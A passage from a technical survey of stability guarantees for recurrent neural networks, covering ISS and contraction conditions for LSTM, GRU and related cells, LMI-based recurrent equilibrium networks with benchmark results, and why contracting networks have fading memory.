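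An ISS proof also gives an explicit bound on the outputs, but Bonassi and colleagues warn that it may be too conservative for checking safety. They instead simulated 2,964 random runs of 2,000 steps each and recorded the largest output. With confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$, the probability that another run from the same distribution exceeds this value is at most 1%. This bound is tighter but does not cover longer runs or inputs chosen to do harm.

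### Changing the cell

In 2017 Laurent and von Brecht introduced the Chaos-Free Network (CFN), a gated cell whose state settles to rest when there is no input. Its update is

$$h_{t+1} = f_t \circ \tanh(h_t) + i_t \circ \tanh(W u_t + b),$$

where both gates still depend on $h_t$ but the candidate does not. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is ISS for any weights. Since $|h_{t+1}| \le \bar f\,|h_t| + \|W\||u_t| + |b|$, the old state always fades.

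They prove incremental ISS only under the extra condition

$$\bar f + \tfrac14\|U_f\| + \tfrac14\,\bar g\,\|U_i\| < 1,$$

where $\bar g$ now bounds the second tanh. A condition of this kind really is needed, as a single unit shows. Let its forget gate be fixed at 0.5, its input gate be $\sigma(10h - 5)$ and its candidate be $\tanh(3u)$. Under a constant input of 1, a copy that starts at 0 settles near 0.016, while one that starts at 2 settles near 1.44. The network is ISS but never forgets which copy it was.

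The Decoupled-Gate Network (DGN), from the same paper, removes $h_t$ from both gates. Differences then shrink by at least the factor $\bar f < 1$ at every step, so the network is incrementally ISS for any weights. In a deep DGN, the gates of each layer still respond to the state of the layer below. However, training can push $\bar f$ very close to 1, so the guarantee does not set a minimum convergence speed.

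Hilgert and Schwung change the GRU so that an LMI can certify its stability. They replace the update gate with a fixed, trainable mixing weight for each neuron, and the reset gate enters the candidate state by addition. The cell then fits the Lurie form, because $\sigma(x) = \tfrac12\tanh(x/2) + \tfrac12$. The modified GRU's average error in predicting the remaining life of jet engines was 20.7, compared with 19.4 for a GRU and 21.2 for an LSTM.

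They also report a stability certificate for a simulated boiler whose control loop uses a three-neuron network of this type as a sensor. This result is doubtful because the controller contains integrators followed by saturation. As with the global condition of La Bella and colleagues, integrators rule out a solution when the slope range includes 0. The solver, which had a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, can only have found a point that nearly satisfies the conditions.

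### Training networks that pass

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues gave the two inequalities directly to a constrained optimiser, which is practical for their LSTM with five units. Larger networks usually need gradient methods that do not handle constraints. Miller and Hardt, who trained stable LSTMs for other tasks, project the weights back onto the allowed set after each update. The control papers instead add a penalty to the loss whenever the left side of the condition exceeds 1 minus a small margin.

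A penalty alone does not ensure that the final weights satisfy the stability condition, so the stopping rule matters. For the GRU, Bonassi and colleagues stop training only when every layer satisfies the condition and the validation error no longer improves. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues check the condition every 25 iterations and save the weights only if they satisfy it and lower the validation error.

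The table shows results on two simulated plants: a chemical reactor whose acidity the model predicts and a system of four water tanks. The fit is 100% minus the prediction error, expressed as a percentage of the output's variation.

| Plant | Network | Guarantee | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | LSTM, constrained | ISS | 98% |
| Reactor | LSTM, penalty | incremental ISS | 96.5% |
| Reactor | CFN | ISS | 96.1% |
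| Reactor | DGN | incremental ISS | 95.6% |
| Tanks | GRU, penalty | incremental ISS | 97.05% |
| Tanks | GRU, unconstrained | none | 97.21% |
| Tanks | CFN | ISS | 94.0% |
| Tanks | DGN | incremental ISS | 92.6% |

The data and the exact definition of fit vary between papers, so the most reliable comparisons are between the two GRUs and between the CFN and DGN on the same plant. The penalty lowered the GRU's accuracy by 0.16 percentage points and increased training from 383 to 640 epochs. Removing the state from the gates lowered the DGN's fit by 0.5 points on the reactor and 1.5 points on the tanks.

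In one case the stable networks were more accurate. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues modelled 12 temperatures in an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles, and both the LSTM and the GRU had a better median fit when trained with the penalty than without it. But they had tuned the layer sizes and learning rates for training with the penalty and reused the same values without it, and the test data came from a single experiment.

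All these plants are stable. In their survey, Bonassi and colleagues warn that forcing stability on a model of an unstable plant may produce a poor model. Even for a stable plant, requiring faster forgetting can make predictions less accurate. In the two-tank experiments of Yoshihara and colleagues, a larger margin in the penalty shortened recovery times but increased the prediction error.

Networks trained without a penalty generally fail the stability conditions. The unconstrained GRU for the four tanks exceeded its condition's limit of 1 by more than 3,000. The unconstrained LSTM and GRU for the oven failed their ISS tests, and the trained CFNs consistently violated the incremental condition.

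### Why the tests are so loose

The margin of 3,000 is weak evidence about the GRU's behaviour, because the condition contains the factor $1/(1 - \bar z) = 1 + e^G$, where $G$ is the largest row sum in the update gate. With $G = 8$ and $\|U_z\|_\infty = 2$, that term alone can reach about 3,000. The forget gate introduces the same exponential factor into the LSTM conditions through $\bar c$.

The tests also combine extremes that cannot occur together. In the one-unit cell, $M$ pairs the forget gate's maximum value, 0.67 or more, with a slope of 1/4, which the gate has only when its value is 0.5. It also pairs the largest possible cell state with a tanh slope of 1, which occurs only at zero. Computing the slopes over the ranges that the gates and the cell state can reach would remove part of this error.

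Another loss comes from the biases. If the forget gate of the one-unit cell has a bias of −3, the gate's value is at most $\sigma(-2.15) \approx 0.10$, so the cell discards at least about 90% of its content at each step. The norm does not depend on the sign of the bias and gives $\bar f = \sigma(3.85) \approx 0.98$, which would allow the cell to retain almost everything. Yoshihara and colleagues keep the sign but never let the bound fall below 0.5. Without that floor, their bound would still be valid and would be about 0.10.

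Finally, a single norm for each weight matrix doesn't show which neurons affect which. The ISS condition for the GRU rejects every network with $\|U_r\|_\infty \ge 2$, because $\bar f$ is at least 0.5. A network whose only recurrent connection is from neuron 2 to neuron 1, with weight 3, therefore fails the condition even though it has no feedback loop between neurons. The problem is worse in wide networks. A row of 497 weights drawn uniformly between $\pm 1/\sqrt{497}$, a common way to initialise a layer of that size, has an absolute sum of about 11.

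Bounding each pair of neurons separately would avoid this. The two-by-two matrix for an LSTM with $n$ units then becomes a nonnegative $2n \times 2n$ matrix, and its spectral radius accounts for the best weighting of the neurons. An LMI could also use the signs of the connections. Once $c$ has a known range, the factors that multiply $\Delta c$ and the change in the gate's input lie in known intervals, so quadratic constraints can describe them as they do other slopes.

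## Networks that are contracting by construction

Penalizing unstable weights during training does not guarantee stability. The alternative is to restrict training to weights that satisfy an LMI. This is awkward to do directly because the weights are known constants in the LMIs presented so far.

### Why the LMI is hard to impose during training

Like the gain LMI, the contraction LMI is non-convex when $W$ is unknown, because it contains the product $QW$ of the multiplier and the weights. Averaging the weights of two certified networks may therefore give a network that has no certificate.

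Even without activations, the average of two stable networks can be unstable. The matrix from the first section with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) gives a stable linear network, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Manchester and colleagues point out that the average of the two is unstable because it has an eigenvalue of 1.25.

Training can enforce such a constraint by projecting the weights back onto the allowed set after every update, or by adding a barrier to the loss that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the set. Each projection requires solving another optimisation problem, and if the set is not convex, the solver may not find the nearest allowed point.

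### A change of variables that makes the set convex

Manchester and colleagues write the linear network as $E h_{t+1} = F h_t$ with an invertible $E$. This is the old network with $A = E^{-1}F$, but many pairs $(E, F)$ now describe it. The difference between two trajectories satisfies $E\Delta h_{t+1} - F\Delta h_t = 0$, so we can subtract $2\Delta h_{t+1}^\top(E\Delta h_{t+1} - F\Delta h_t)$ from the contraction inequality without changing it. Demanding the result for all vectors gives

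$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -F \\ -F^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 ,$$

which is linear in $E$, $F$ and $P$ together. It also guarantees that $E$ is invertible, because $E + E^\top \succ P \succ 0$. No stable linear network is lost, since $E = P$ and $F = PA$ turn the condition into the usual Lyapunov inequality.

Averaging in the new variables preserves stability. The two stable matrices above have certificates $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ and $P = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Setting $E = P$ and $F = PA$ for each and averaging gives $E = 50.5\,I$ and an $F$ with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25). The largest eigenvalue of $E^{-1}F$ is about 0.025, so the averaged network is now stable.

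The multiplier needs a similar substitution. For the discrete-time firing-rate network, *Contracting Neural Networks* treats $QW$ as a single unknown, then recovers $W$ by dividing each row of $QW$ by the corresponding diagonal entry of $Q$. Revay and colleagues' 2020 parameterisation uses both substitutions in a more general model, and its constraints are jointly convex in the weights, the certificate, the multiplier and the gain bound.

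Even when the constraint is convex, the training algorithm has to handle a linear matrix inequality (LMI) at every iteration. Revay and colleagues say that this limits such methods to relatively small networks.

### Removing the constraint

A *direct parameterisation* maps any vector of real numbers to a network that satisfies the constraint, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust these numbers freely. The construction works because $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ is positive definite for every matrix $X$ and every $\epsilon > 0$. We set the LMI matrix equal to a matrix $H$ of this form and compute the weights from its blocks, rather than searching for weights that make the LMI matrix positive definite.

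With a single state and no activation, the LMI matrix has the entries $2E - P$, $-F$ and $P$. Setting it equal to $H$ gives $P = H_{22}$, $F = -H_{12}$ and $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22})$, so

$$A = \frac{F}{E} = \frac{-2H_{12}}{H_{11} + H_{22}} .$$

Since $H$ is positive definite, $|H_{12}| < \sqrt{H_{11}H_{22}} \le \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22})$, so $|A| < 1$ for every choice of $X$. For one state, $A = \tanh(x)$ would also work, but the block construction works for matrices of any size.

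It does not carry over directly to the 2020 model, because the LMI's block for the activations is $2Q$, which must be diagonal, and the corresponding block of $X^\top X$ generally is not. Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) solve this by adding connections between the activations.

### The recurrent equilibrium network

A REN extends the Lurie form by one matrix, $D$, through which the activations of a time step feed each other within that step:

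$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B w_t + B_u u_t + b_h, \qquad v_t = C h_t + D w_t + D_u u_t + b_v, \qquad w_t = \phi(v_t).$$

The output is $y_t = C_y h_t + D_y w_t + b_y$. The variable $w_t$ appears on both sides of $w_t = \phi(D w_t + \dots)$, so each time step contains an implicit network of the kind Jafarpour and colleagues studied.

Such an equation may have no solution or several. For one neuron with ReLU and $D = 1$, the equation $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(w + b)$ has no solution if $b > 0$ and infinitely many if $b = 0$. The layer is *well-posed*, meaning that it has exactly one solution for every input, if some positive diagonal $Q$ satisfies

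$$2Q - QD - D^\top Q \succ 0 .$$

For one neuron, the condition reduces to $D < 1$. If two solutions differ by $\Delta w$, their activation inputs differ by $D\Delta w$, so the slope constraint gives $2\Delta w^\top Q(D\Delta w - \Delta w) \ge 0$. The left side equals $-\Delta w^\top(2Q - QD - D^\top Q)\Delta w$, which is negative unless $\Delta w = 0$, so the two solutions must be equal.

The contraction LMI for the whole network, in the form that Manchester and colleagues give, is

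$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -EA & -EB \\ -A^\top E^\top & P & -C^\top Q \\ -B^\top E^\top & -QC & 2Q - QD - D^\top Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 .$$

Its last diagonal block is the well-posedness condition, so a network that passes needs no separate check. That block can now be any positive definite matrix, because $D$ can supply whatever $2Q$ lacks. With $n$ states and $q$ neurons, take a free square matrix $X$ of size $2n + q$, set $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$, and equate the blocks:

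$$P = H_{22}, \quad E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22} + Z_1), \quad A = -E^{-1}H_{12}, \quad B = -E^{-1}H_{13},$$

$$C = -Q^{-1}H_{32}, \qquad D = I - \tfrac12 Q^{-1}(H_{33} + Z_2).$$

The matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are skew-symmetric and otherwise free, since they cancel in the LMI. The entries of $Q$ are exponentials of free parameters, which keeps them positive. The input weights, output weights and biases do not affect contraction, so they are also free.

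For example, with one state and one neuron, let $X$ have rows (1, −1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let $Q = 2$. Then $X^\top X$, which is already positive definite, has rows (1, −1, −1), (−1, 2, 1) and (−1, 1, 2), and the network is

$$h_{t+1} = \tfrac23 h_t + \tfrac23 w_t, \qquad w_t = \phi(0.5\,w_t - 0.5\,h_t + u_t).$$

For ReLU, the implicit equation has the solution $w_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2u_t - h_t)$. The difference between two states therefore shrinks to at most two thirds of its size at each step.

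In exact arithmetic, every $X$ gives a contracting network. Every network that satisfies the LMI, including the two-neuron network, also comes from some $X$, once its certificate is scaled up enough to accommodate $\epsilon I$. No $X$ gives a contracting network that fails the LMI.

### Prescribing a gain and simplifying the implicit layer

To cap the incremental gain at $\gamma$, Revay and colleagues add another positive semidefinite term to $H$. Stack $EB_u$, a zero block and $QD_u$ into a matrix $G$, and a zero block, $C_y^\top$ and $D_y^\top$ into a matrix $J$. Then set

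$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(GG^\top + JJ^\top\right)$$

and read off the blocks as before, treating $EB_u$ and $QD_u$ as free parameters. The added term is exactly what the input and output contribute to the gain LMI.

The simplest case is a network with one state and no recurrence, $h_{t+1} = B_u u_t$ and $y_t = C_y h_t$. Write $g$ for $EB_u$, set $X = 0$ and neglect $\epsilon$. Then $E = (g^2 + C_y^2)/(2\gamma)$, and the gain is

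$$|B_u C_y| = \frac{2\gamma\,|g\,C_y|}{g^2 + C_y^2} \le \gamma .$$

$E$ grows with the free parameters, so the gain stays at or below $\gamma$ however large they become. This version has no direct path from the input to the output, but the input can still affect the output through the activations.

The implicit layer adds computation to every time step because it requires solving an equation, so a training sequence of 1,024 steps requires 1,024 solutions. In their experiments, Revay and colleagues solved this equation with Peaceman–Rachford splitting and needed a second iterative method to compute the solution's gradient.

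The *acyclic* variant avoids the iteration by making $D$ strictly lower triangular, so that each neuron receives input only from neurons earlier in the list. One pass through the neurons then gives the exact solution. The construction sets $Q$ to half the diagonal of $H_{33}$ and $QD$ to minus the part of $H_{33}$ below the diagonal, so $Q$ and $Z_2$ can no longer be chosen freely.

### Models that the REN contains

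Revay and colleagues show that many familiar models are special cases:

| Restriction | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| $D = 0$ | the 2020 convex model, with all stable linear systems and the earlier sets of contracting recurrent networks |
| no state | Lipschitz-bounded implicit networks |
| no state, layer weights just below the diagonal of $D$ | feedforward networks of any depth |
| $B = 0$, output only from $w_t$ | Wiener models: a linear system followed by a static nonlinearity |
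| $C = 0$, $B_u = 0$ | Hammerstein models: a static nonlinearity followed by a linear system |
| $A$ shifts stored inputs along, $B = 0$ | nonlinear functions of a finite input history |

LSTM and GRU cells are missing from the list because their gates multiply signals.

### The F-16 benchmark

The vibration data come from an F-16 with a shaker on one wing and three accelerometers on the structure. Revay and colleagues trained on four experiments and tested on three others, each with 73,728 samples. All the models had about 118,000 parameters. In a REN with 75 states and 150 neurons, $X$ alone accounts for 90,000 of these, although the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ computed from it together have only 50,625 entries.

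The table adds the test errors, as a percentage of the size of the true output, to the sensitivities that gradient ascent found.

| Cap on gain | Observed sensitivity, acyclic | Test error, acyclic | Test error, full $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% | 16.8% |

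A cap of 40 reduced the observed sensitivity by more than half but added about four percentage points of error. A cap of 10 nearly doubled the error. The acyclic networks, in which $D$ is restricted to be triangular, had slightly lower errors throughout than the networks with unrestricted $D$.

The certificates are nearly tight for caps up to 40, but the gap at 100 is wider. Without a cap (bottom row), training produced a network with an observed sensitivity of 91, which a cap of 100 would seem to permit. Under that cap, however, training produced a network with an observed sensitivity of only 61 and a higher error. One possible explanation is that the LMI certifies a gain of 100 only for networks whose true gain is well below 100. Another is that the uncapped network's true gain exceeds 100, in which case the cap would have excluded it even with a perfect certificate.

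The LSTM's test error was slightly higher than that of the RENs with loose caps or no cap. Under one small attack, the LSTM and the plain recurrent network amplified the disturbance by a factor of 290 in one case and 980 in the other, compared with 37 and 8.6 for two capped RENs. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with noisy training data, the RENs were typically about 1% as sensitive as the plain network.

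The implicit layer also improved accuracy. On the F-16 data, an uncapped network of the 2020 type, with $D = 0$, had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. The REN needed about as many training epochs as the LSTM, but epoch counts are a poor guide to training time here because each REN step takes more computation.

### State estimators and controllers

Guaranteed contraction is especially useful for state estimation. If an observer is contracting and the true state trajectory is one of its solutions, every estimate converges to the true state. Revay and colleagues trained a REN as an observer for a simulated reaction–diffusion process with 51 grid points and one sensor in the middle. The network learned to predict the next state from the current state, the boundary value and the measurement. Its estimate quickly converged to the true state from a wrong initial state, while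 a copy of the simulation started from the same wrong state did not.

The network is contracting by construction, but the true trajectory satisfies its equations only approximately, because the trained network makes small prediction errors. If these errors are bounded, the earlier result for observers gives a bound on the final estimation error.

The Youla–Kučera parameterisation describes every linear controller that stabilises a given linear plant. Each consists of one fixed stabilising controller plus a stable system that reacts to the difference between measured and predicted outputs. If a contracting network replaces this stable system, the closed loop is still contracting. *React to Surprises* (2025) combines this result with the REN construction, so that any vector of real numbers yields a stabilising nonlinear controller.

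Revay and colleagues tried a simple version on a linear plant with limited control force. They drew the internal weights of a REN with 500 neurons at random and optimised only its output layer, which is a convex problem. The resulting controller responded strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones. A linear controller's response is proportional to the disturbance, so keeping it within the force limit for large disturbances also weakened its response to small ones.

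The REN has several variants. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes a continuous-time version called NodeREN. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) constructs a version with an explicit inverse that belongs to the same class.

### An exact formula for firing-rate weights

For the continuous-time firing-rate network, *Contracting Neural Networks* gives a formula for $W$ itself. Eliminating the lower-right block of the LMI leaves

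$$(P + QW)^\top Q^{-1}(P + QW) \preceq 4(1-c)P .$$

This holds exactly when $Q^{-1/2}(P + QW) = 2\sqrt{1-c}\;S P^{1/2}$ for some matrix $S$ with spectral norm at most 1. Solving for $W$ gives

$$W = Q^{-1/2}\left(2\sqrt{1-c}\,S - Q^{-1/2}P^{1/2}\right)P^{1/2} .$$

The formula produces exactly the matrices $W$ that pass the test at rate $c$. We compute the matrices in it from free parameters, using exponentials for $Q$, $Y^\top Y + \epsilon I$ for $P$, and $X(I + X^\top X)^{-1/2}$ for $S$. For a single neuron with $r = \sqrt{P/Q}$, the formula becomes $W = 2\sqrt{1-c}\,S r - r^2$, which is at most $1 - c$ and can be arbitrarily negative. These are exactly the weights for which one neuron contracts at rate $c$.

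The paper applies the formula to image classification with an implicit network $x = \phi(W(u)x + B(u))$, where other networks compute the parameters of $W$ and the vector $B$ from the image $u$. It compares this network with other models, including MON (the Euclidean method from the section on other norms) and LBEN (the Lipschitz-bounded implicit network that the REN contains).

| Task | New network | MON | LBEN |
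|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.33% (89,000 parameters) | 99.1% (84,000) | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.27% (134,000) | 74.0% (172,000) | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented data | 82.30% (134,000) | 82.0% (854,000) | – |

With augmented data, the new network matches MON with less than a sixth of the parameters. The paper attributes this to greater expressivity, but the network both allows a larger set of matrices than MON and uses weights that depend on the image. The paper does not test these changes separately, so the formula's own contribution is unclear. The iteration is guaranteed to converge to a single equilibrium for each image, but this does not bound the network's gain. A small change to the image also changes $W$, and contraction for each fixed $W$ does not limit how far the equilibrium moves.

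### Assemblies of contracting subnetworks

Kozachkov and colleagues start from networks that already contract and constrain only the connections between them. Subnetwork $i$ is a continuous-time Hopfield network with state $x_i$ and certificate $P_i$, and it receives the linear input $L_{ij}x_j$ from subnetwork $j$. For any free matrices $B_{ij}$, they set

$$L_{ij} = B_{ij} - P_i^{-1}B_{ji}^\top P_j .$$

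This makes $P_i L_{ij} = -L_{ji}^\top P_j$. The term from $j$ to $i$ then cancels the term from $i$ to $j$ in the derivative of the total squared distance $\sum_i \Delta x_i^\top P_i \Delta x_i$. The assembly contracts no matter how strong the connections are, and it can serve as a subnetwork in a larger assembly.

The connections in the assembly are linear, so both are always active and the cancellation is exact. In the earlier example with weights 4 and −4, the connections pass through ReLU activations. Inputs can switch one connection off while the other stays on, so that network is not contracting.

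Kozachkov and colleagues tested assemblies on images presented one pixel at a time. In one version, they generated sparse random subnetworks that satisfied a contraction condition, froze them, and trained only the connections between them, because they had found no way to train the internal weights while keeping the condition satisfied. In a second version, they used a different condition that let them train all the weights. They report better results than any earlier recurrent network with a stability guarantee.

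### Reducing and speeding up trained models

A trained REN comes with its certificate $P$, which makes it possible to shrink the model without solving another LMI. In *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, Shakib (2025) replaces the state $h$ by $Uz$, where $z$ has fewer entries and the columns of $U$ are linearly independent. After each step, the matrix

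$$R = (U^\top P U)^{-1}U^\top P$$

maps the new state back to the smaller one. The product $UR$ is the orthogonal projection in the norm weighted by $P$, and an orthogonal projection never lengthens a difference. The reduced network therefore keeps the contraction factor and gain bound of the original for every choice of $U$, even with a single state.

Accuracy depends on $U$, which Shakib chooses with an iterative algorithm that matches the response of the linear part. The algorithm may not converge, but the guarantees hold at every iteration. On a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a gain bound of 2, reduction to 10 states typically changed the output by a few percent. The method doesn't reduce the number of neurons, so $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ still have 12,100 entries, down from 40,000. A trained network may be harder or easier to reduce than a random one.

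The implicit layer is the larger obstacle to speed. Even the acyclic version computes its neurons one after another, so it makes poor use of a GPU's parallelism. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets $D = 0$ and replaces the activation layer with a deep feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Several direct parameterisations of such networks exist. The linear part must have a gain below 1 from $w$ to $v$, so that a difference shrinks each time it goes around the loop. A block construction like the one above guarantees this.

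Training can rescale the signals between the two parts, so the requirement is less restrictive than it looks. For example, the two-neuron network satisfies it even though its $W$ has spectral norm 1.3. If $\phi$ has slope between 0 and 1, the function $2\phi(x) - x$ has slope between −1 and 1. Replacing $\phi$ with this function in the loop and moving the remainder into the linear part gives the linear part a gain of about 0.74.

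For the same number of parameters, a feedforward part with $L$ layers has about $\sqrt L$ times as many neurons as an implicit layer. Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs of similar size on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPU. One step of the F-16 model took 12.6 microseconds with an R2DN and 283 with a REN. Across five tasks, including state estimation, control and image classification, R2DN inference was 14.5 to 45.7 times faster. Training was also much faster, especially on tasks with long sequences. The ratios would probably be smaller on a CPU, where computing neurons in order causes less of a slowdown.

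Accuracy was similar on most tasks. The R2DN was slightly worse on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, but better as an observer for the reaction–diffusion process. All these experiments used networks with guaranteed contraction but no cap on the gain. The capped version omits the direct linear path from input to output, and Barbara and colleagues expect that this omission may reduce accuracy when the cap is tight.

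## Why contracting networks forget: finite windows and long-term memory

In a contracting network, the same inequality makes the effects of a wrong initial state and of every old input fade, including inputs the network should retain.

### The truncation lemma

Suppose the update $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, u_t)$ contracts by a factor $\rho$ at each step in some norm, and an input change of size $e$ moves the next state by at most $Le$. Suppose also that $|u_t| \le B$, $h_0 = 0$ and $f(0,0) = 0$. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2019) compare this network with a truncated copy that starts from zero $k$ steps before time $t$ and then reads the same inputs.

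The state can never grow large, because $|h_{t+1}| \le \rho\,|h_t| + LB$ and therefore $|h_t| \le LB/(1-\rho)$. When the copy starts from zero, the two states are thus at most $LB/(1-\rho)$ apart. From then on both networks read the same inputs, so the distance shrinks by $\rho$ at each step:

$$|h_t - h_t^{(k)}| \;\le\; \rho^k\,\frac{LB}{1-\rho} .$$

This is at most $\epsilon$ once

$$k \;\ge\; \log_{1/\rho} \frac{LB}{(1-\rho)\,\epsilon} .$$

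The required window length $k$ does not depend on $t$, so the same $k$ works for sequences of any length. The table gives $k$ for $LB = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Contraction factor | Steps to halve a difference | Bound on the state | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

The required window grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold adds about 22 steps at $\rho = 0.9$ and 229 at $\rho = 0.99$. The bound cannot be tightened under these assumptions, because the linear network $h_{t+1} = \rho h_t + u_t$ approaches it under a constant input of size $B$.

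For the two-neuron network, the norm with contraction factor 0.8 gives a window of 32 steps when $|u_t| \le 1$. With tanh, the states always lie between −1 and 1, so 26 steps are enough without any bound on the inputs.

The truncated copy is a feedforward network with $k$ layers that share their weights, so solver-based verifiers can handle it. Miller and Hardt point out that without weight sharing, it would have $k$ times as many weights as the recurrent network.

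### What truncation does to training

The lemma compares two networks with the same weights. Miller and Hardt also prove that training the truncated network leads to nearly the same weights as training the full one. Both training runs start from the same weights and use projected gradient descent, which returns the weights after every step to a set that keeps the network contracting.

At equal weights, the two gradients differ by at most $\gamma k \rho^k$, where $\gamma$ grows like $(1-\rho)^{-2}$. A change in the weights alters the gradient by at most $\beta$ times its size, where $\beta$ grows like $(1-\rho)^{-3}$. With step size $\alpha_i$, the distance $\delta_i$ between the two sets of weights therefore satisfies

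$$\delta_{i+1} \le (1 + \alpha_i\beta)\,\delta_i + \alpha_i\gamma k\rho^k .$$

The theorem assumes that the step size decays as $\alpha_i = \alpha/i$. Over $N$ steps, the factors $1 + \alpha_i\beta$ then multiply to no more than a power of $N$, and

$$\delta_N \le \alpha\gamma k \rho^k N^{\alpha\beta + 1} .$$

Since $\rho^k$ shrinks exponentially, a window that grows with $\log N$ keeps the two sets of weights close. With a constant step size, the same factors would multiply to $(1+\alpha\beta)^N$, and the argument would need a window proportional to $N$.

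Miller and Hardt checked the assumption on random linear systems and tanh networks with $\rho = 0.75$. The distance between the weights followed the bound when the step size decayed like $1/i$, but not when it was constant or decayed like $1/\sqrt{i}$. Networks with different weights can still make similar predictions, so truncated training may work well at ordinary learning rates, although the theorem does not cover those rates.

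The bound's constants also limit its practical use. If the constant hidden in $\beta$ were 1, $\beta$ would be 1,000 at $\rho = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound would then require a window of about 66,000 time steps for 1,000 gradient steps, whereas 66 time steps are enough once training is over.

### Why a contracting network cannot hold a bit

Suppose the first input encodes a bit, 0 or 1, that a network must remember, and all later inputs are the same in both cases. Contraction shrinks the difference between the two resulting states at every step. If the states start 2 apart and $\rho = 0.9$, they are less than 0.01 apart after 51 steps.

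In exact arithmetic, the bit might survive. For example, the network $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t$ keeps the sign of its initial state forever. But to recover that sign, a readout would have to amplify the state by a factor that grows without limit, and any small unknown disturbance could erase it.

A finite incremental gain $\gamma$ also rules out permanent memory, even in a network that is not contracting. If a change in one early input changes the output by a lasting amount of size $d$, the energy of the output change grows by $d^2$ at every step while the energy of the input change stays the same, so no finite $\gamma$ can bound their ratio for every horizon.

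The gradients of a contracting network vanish for the same reason. The derivative of $h_T$ with respect to $h_t$ has norm at most $\rho^{T-t}$, which is less than 0.00003 after 100 steps when $\rho = 0.9$. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about how an early input affected a late error.

Control theorists use the name *fading memory* for the general property that the present output depends little on the distant past. In a contracting network, two input sequences $u$ and $u'$ that start from the same state lead to states that differ by at most

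$$L \sum_{j \ge 0} \rho^j\, |u_{t-1-j} - u'_{t-1-j}| ,$$

so an input counts for less the older it is. *State-space fading memory* (2026) describes a theorem of Boyd and Chua on such systems. Under mild assumptions, a linear system followed by a static nonlinear readout can approximate any time-invariant operator with fading memory. A contracting network therefore remembers nothing that a large enough set of linear filters could not also supply to a feedforward network.

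Fading memory need not be exponential. The example from Tran and colleagues, $h_{t+1} = h_t/\sqrt{1 + h_t^2}$, forgets its initial state only at the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) notes that definitions of fading memory also vary. *Echoes of the Past* (2025) separates the forgetting of past states from the forgetting of past inputs and relates both to fading memory.

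### Latches and their vanishing gradients

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) sets three requirements for a network with long-term memory: it must store information for an arbitrary time, resist noise in its inputs, and be trainable in reasonable time. A contracting network resists noise but cannot store information indefinitely.

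The neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + u_t)$ from the first section, which has stable equilibria near ±0.96, can store one bit in the sign of its state. Two steps with an input of 2 move the state from −0.96 to 0.97. If no later input exceeds 0.53 in size, the interval from 0.71 to 1 is invariant, so the state stays in it and its sign does not change. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of storage latching.

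"Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult" proves that robust latching makes the third requirement, trainability, hard to meet. To resist noise, the state must stay where the update shrinks small differences, since elsewhere a disturbance could grow and push the state toward the other stored value. But the gradient that reaches an early time step is multiplied by these same shrinking factors, so it fades as the time gap grows.

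In the example, inputs of size at most 0.4 keep the latched state above 0.87. In that range, each step multiplies small differences by less than 0.5, so after 20 steps the derivative is below one millionth. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about how a different early input would have stored the other bit. Gradients can vanish even in a network with permanent memory, not only in one that forgets.

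Bengio and colleagues tested a latching neuron that had to hold a bit from the first three inputs until the end of a noisy sequence. With an initial self-connection of 1.25, training rarely succeeded on long sequences. Noise was probably a cause, along with vanishing gradients. At that weight the latch withstands a constant input of only 0.08, while the noise had variance 0.2, so the noise would often have erased the bit unless the weight increased.

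Even a strong latch eventually forgets under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, because a large enough disturbance will occur at some point. This helps explain how latches can exist even though *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* proves that state-space systems have fading memory for generic inputs, whatever their design.

The 1994 theorem applies to networks that store information in attractors where the dynamics contract. *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies* (Johnston et al., 2025) found that recurrent networks can learn other dynamics, and that the learning rate strongly affects whether they learn long-term dependencies.

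*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) examined more than 35,000 trained networks and found two mechanisms for short-term memory. Some networks used regions where the state moves very slowly, and others used limit cycles, in which the state repeats a closed path. A contracting network can have slow regions if its contraction factor is close to 1. Under constant input, it cannot have a limit cycle, because all its trajectories converge to a single equilibrium.

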